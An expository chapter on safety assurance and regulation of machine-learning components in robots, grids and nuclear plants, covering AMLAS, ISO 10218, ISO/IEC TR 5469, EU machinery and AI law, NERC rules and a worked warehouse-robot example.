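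Real projects combine several kinds of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater robot that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers set out the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation and supported it with simulations, runtime monitors and proofs about the neural networks that interpret the robot's sonar. In a second project, the safety case centred on a drone's ability to retrace its path and land after losing its signal in a mine. Farrell and colleagues still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem.

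### AMLAS

If a learned component does carry a safety requirement, the safety case has to cover how engineers specified, trained and tested it. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building that part of the argument. Suppose the warehouse robot used a camera and a neural network to detect people instead of the laser scanner. The developer would work through six stages:

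1. **Scope.** Identify what the whole robot needs from the network. Here, it must report any person within 4 metres in time for the robot to stop.
2. **Requirements.** Restate this in terms that suit a network, such as the largest acceptable share of missed people and the lighting in which that limit applies.
3. **Data.** Specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, in separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
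4. **Learning.** Train the network, and record why the developers chose its design and settings.
5. **Verification.** Test the network on data its developers have not seen, and add proofs where possible.
6. **Deployment.** Check the network on the robot's own camera and computer, and monitor whether conditions still match the assumptions.

Each stage comes with a template argument for developers to fill in. They can return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem, for example if the verification data contain nobody in a wheelchair.

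AMLAS does not set a pass mark, so a completed template can still contain weak evidence. Suppose the robot meets ten people an hour, every missed person leads to a collision, and the target is fewer than 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. The network may then miss at most one person in ten million. By the 3/N rule, testers would need about 30 million independent encounters without a miss to show this from trials alone. The planner behind the limiter has no part in detecting people, so the first stage rules out most of this work for it.

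### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She preferred that engineers search for ways a system could become dangerous.

Her best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% unclassified.

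Defenders reply that this was a badly made safety case, and that a checklist can also become a paper exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby later proposed that authors record "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and show how they resolved each one.

The warehouse example has such a defeater. A person can step out from behind a rack 1.5 metres ahead of the robot, although the first claim assumes that people come into view 4 metres away. At 1.5 m/s, the robot cannot stop in time. To make the claim true, the limiter would have to hold the robot to about 0.77 m/s near the ends of racks. An author who only collected brake tests could easily miss the defeater, because every test would pass.

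The reply is partly convincing, but a developer who wants approval has little reason to look hard for defeaters, so the method works best when someone independent looks for them. Neither side has much controlled evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents.

### Safety standards for robots

ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for manufacturers and another for the companies that install the robots. Both manufacturers and installers have to assess the risks, give each safety function a required performance level, and verify the result. When people share the robot's workspace, the robot can either limit the force and pressure of any contact or keep a protective distance, which is calculated much like the 2.97 metres above but with extra allowances for sensor error. The 2025 edition also covers cyberattacks that could affect safety.

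The performance levels apply to safety functions, not to the program that chooses the robot's task. A learned planner can therefore move a certified arm if certified functions limit the arm's speed, force and reach. A learned component that served as a safety function would have to reach the same performance level as a conventional one.

Company announcements rarely show whether an assessor has accepted a trained network as a safety function. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced certification of a robot arm that works without a fence at up to 10 m/s, with 47 safety functions at PL d. The company credits "Physical AI", but its announcement describes proximity detection and does not identify any certified function as a trained network. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that an assessor has accepted such a network.

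Humanoids and other balancing robots fit the existing standards badly, because many safety functions end by cutting the power, which can make these robots fall. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground releases about 530 joules when it falls, as much as a 5-kilogram tool dropped from nearly 11 metres. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. According to an account in ZDNet Korea (2026) by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation association A3, the standard will define its scope by this need for balance rather than by the number of legs, partly because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and they aim to publish it around May 2028.

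Until then, manufacturers have to work from more general rules. European machinery law requires that machines be stable enough not to fall over in use and that a power failure not create a hazard. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. A humanoid might meet the stability and power-failure requirements by having a backup battery that lets it crouch, or by working where nobody can stand within falling distance, but the general rules do not specify how much battery capacity or separation is enough. Research offers limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

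### Functional safety and AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, links AI to functional safety, the field that deals with safety functions and their failure rates. It gives guidance rather than requirements and sorts AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can engineers show that the technology is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional-safety standards |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but they can identify additional methods that fill the gap |
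| III | No, because they know of no adequate set of methods |

A four-neuron voltage curve that an engineer can read line by line would probably belong in Class I. A large camera network could belong in Class II or III, depending on what its developers can show about it. A technology's class therefore depends on the state of verification methods and can change.

The report also separates uses of AI by how closely they affect safety. AI can carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, or work outside it while affecting how often the machine needs it. The warehouse planner is of the last kind, because unsafe plans would make the limiter brake more often. A camera network that triggers the brakes carries out a safety function, so it needs much stronger evidence.

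ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which relies on TS 22440 for some AI software, seems to follow the same scheme.

### Learned safety functions in EU machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. A correction changed the date from the 14 January given in the first printed version, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives 20 January after this year's amendments. The regulation covers most industrial robots but not cars, aircraft, high-voltage switchgear or transformers.

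Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories require an independent assessor. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, two of these concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The warehouse planner belongs to neither category because it does not ensure a safety function. A camera network that triggers the brakes might belong to one of them.

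Whether it does depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Most networks in machines stop learning before delivery. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term covers these too, because learned behaviour raises the same concerns whenever the learning took place. The rule on risk assessment, which IBF Solutions quotes, suggests that it does not. The rule calls for manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a network with fixed weights does not evolve.

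The reasons for requiring an outside assessor support the broader reading. A category belongs on the list if it poses a serious risk and, for example, lacks suitable standards or involves new technology for which risk assessment is uncertain. Both problems affect fixed networks too. A manufacturer who relies on the narrower reading therefore takes a legal risk, at least until the European Commission or a court decides which reading is correct.

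A change to a machine already on the market counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Retraining the warehouse planner would rarely meet these conditions while the limiter stays the same, but retraining a learned person detector could, unless the manufacturer had planned the retraining from the start.

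The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, also changed how machinery law relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A robot with a learned safety function would otherwise have had to meet the technical requirements of both laws. The Commission must now add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation's general requirements already apply to learned safety functions, but the new AI-specific ones do not yet.

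### When AI in energy supply is high-risk

The AI Act places its strictest technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. Their developers have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. In energy, the category covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity, gas or heating supply.

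These obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026. This year's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for energy supply and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then.

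The amendment also redefined "safety component" as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Its preamble excludes AI that only optimises performance or improves efficiency from the first part of the definition. The preamble does not specify how the second part would apply to, for example, a learned voltage controller that is meant to save energy but could damage equipment if it failed.

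The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, before the amendment became law. The draft sets a narrow test, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company using it must be one that its government has formally designated as critical. A hotel's learned cooling controller would fall outside this category because it does not manage energy supply.

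The draft's examples show how fine the distinctions can be:

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar or drones that protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that gives a human operator extra information to check | No |
| Demand forecasts, with separate systems handling safety | No |
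| Warnings of likely outages, on which an operator may act | No |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
| Patrol robots in a heating plant that can detect problems but not intervene | No |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, since both inform a person who then decides. Forecasts of grid imbalances are also hard to classify. The European Commission accepts in its examples that a faulty forecast could mislead operators and traders and affect grid stability, but it does not count the system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. The forecasting system therefore faces less strict rules than a camera that guards a substation fence.

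Under this approach, companies do not have to certify every forecasting tool, and they have an incentive to keep safety functions separate. But operators may come to rely on advice that the rules treat as optional. If a learned tool replaces a slower security study, its errors can matter as much as those of an automatic controller.

The developer of a high-risk system for energy supply may carry out the conformity assessment itself. EU law can therefore require an outside assessor for a learned safety function in a single robot but not for one in a national grid. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers who retrain a network will have to judge whether that counts as a significant change.

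### Grid rules in North America

NERC's mandatory reliability standards mostly specify what grid operators must achieve and leave the choice of software to them. For example, transmission operators must assess their system's state at least once every 30 minutes. They also need a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind these assessments, showing that quality to control room staff, and dealing with problems. An operator could use a neural network to screen possible faults under these rules, but would have to explain how staff find out when its answers are unreliable.

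Certified human operators remain responsible for real-time decisions, and conventional relays protect the equipment. A 2024 NERC white paper on machine learning in real-time operations treats the technology mainly as support for those operators. It is guidance and creates no new obligations. However, the cybersecurity standards require utilities to authorise and document software changes on their more important control systems, so a utility that retrains a model on such a system would probably have to do the same for the new version.

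New York is at an earlier stage. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, along with their policies for managing it. The order opens an inquiry and does not report findings, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include false outputs, cyberattacks and systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions.

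The order covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a chatbot and a learned grid controller both belong on the list. An inventory this broad would give regulators the kind of information that RAND recommended collecting, but would not show which systems are safe. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. None of these uses involves directly controlling the grid.

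### Nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They recognised that AI could improve safety and efficiency, but considered it difficult at present to estimate how often an AI component would fail. They advised designers to consider the consequences of a failure and to build the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe if the component fails.

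This position is consistent with the older rules on single failures and claimed failure rates, which apply to reactor protection whatever technology it uses. A neural network used for reactor protection would need exceptional evidence to meet them. A learned system that detects a worn pump or recommends a maintenance date is much easier to justify, provided that existing inspections continue.

### A learned safety function or a conventional safeguard

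Most of these rules do not forbid using a learned component as the safety function, but they differ in what its developer has to show.

| Rule or guidance | Position on a learned safety function |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Must reach the same performance level as a conventional one |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Possible for Class I, and for Class II with additional methods |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Allowed, with an independent assessor if its behaviour is "self-evolving" |
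| EU AI Act, energy supply | Allowed if it meets the high-risk requirements, which start in December 2027 |
| NERC standards | No separate rule, but human operators and conventional protection remain in place |
| Joint nuclear principles | Not excluded, but the surrounding system should contain its failures |
| New York's order | No position yet |

A conventional safeguard is usually easier to get approved than a learned one, because engineers can calculate its failure rate, test it fully and leave it unchanged while they retrain everything else. A learned replacement might need evidence on the scale of the 30 million encounters in the camera example, and each retraining could make some of that evidence obsolete.

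The argument for learned safety functions is that conventional ones miss hazards too. The warehouse robot's laser scanner cannot detect a person who leans into its path above the beam, and it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. Suppose 20 of every 100 dangerous encounters involve someone above the beam. Adding a camera network that detected 95% of these people would reduce the misses from 20 to one, although the network's own failure rate would be far too high for PL d. For a car approaching a pedestrian, or a humanoid about to lose its balance on stairs, engineers may have no simple safeguard that works.

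A learned function can work alongside a conventional safety system if it can only add caution. The camera network could make the warehouse robot brake earlier but never raise the limiter's speed cap. False alarms would slow the robot's work, but if the network missed someone, the robot would be no less safe than with the scanner alone, as long as nobody had relaxed the other precautions.

This is harder to arrange on a power grid, where engineers often cannot identify one direction as the cautious one. Supplying more reactive power, for example, helps when the voltage is low but is harmful when it is high. A learned grid controller therefore needs a safeguard with both upper and lower limits.
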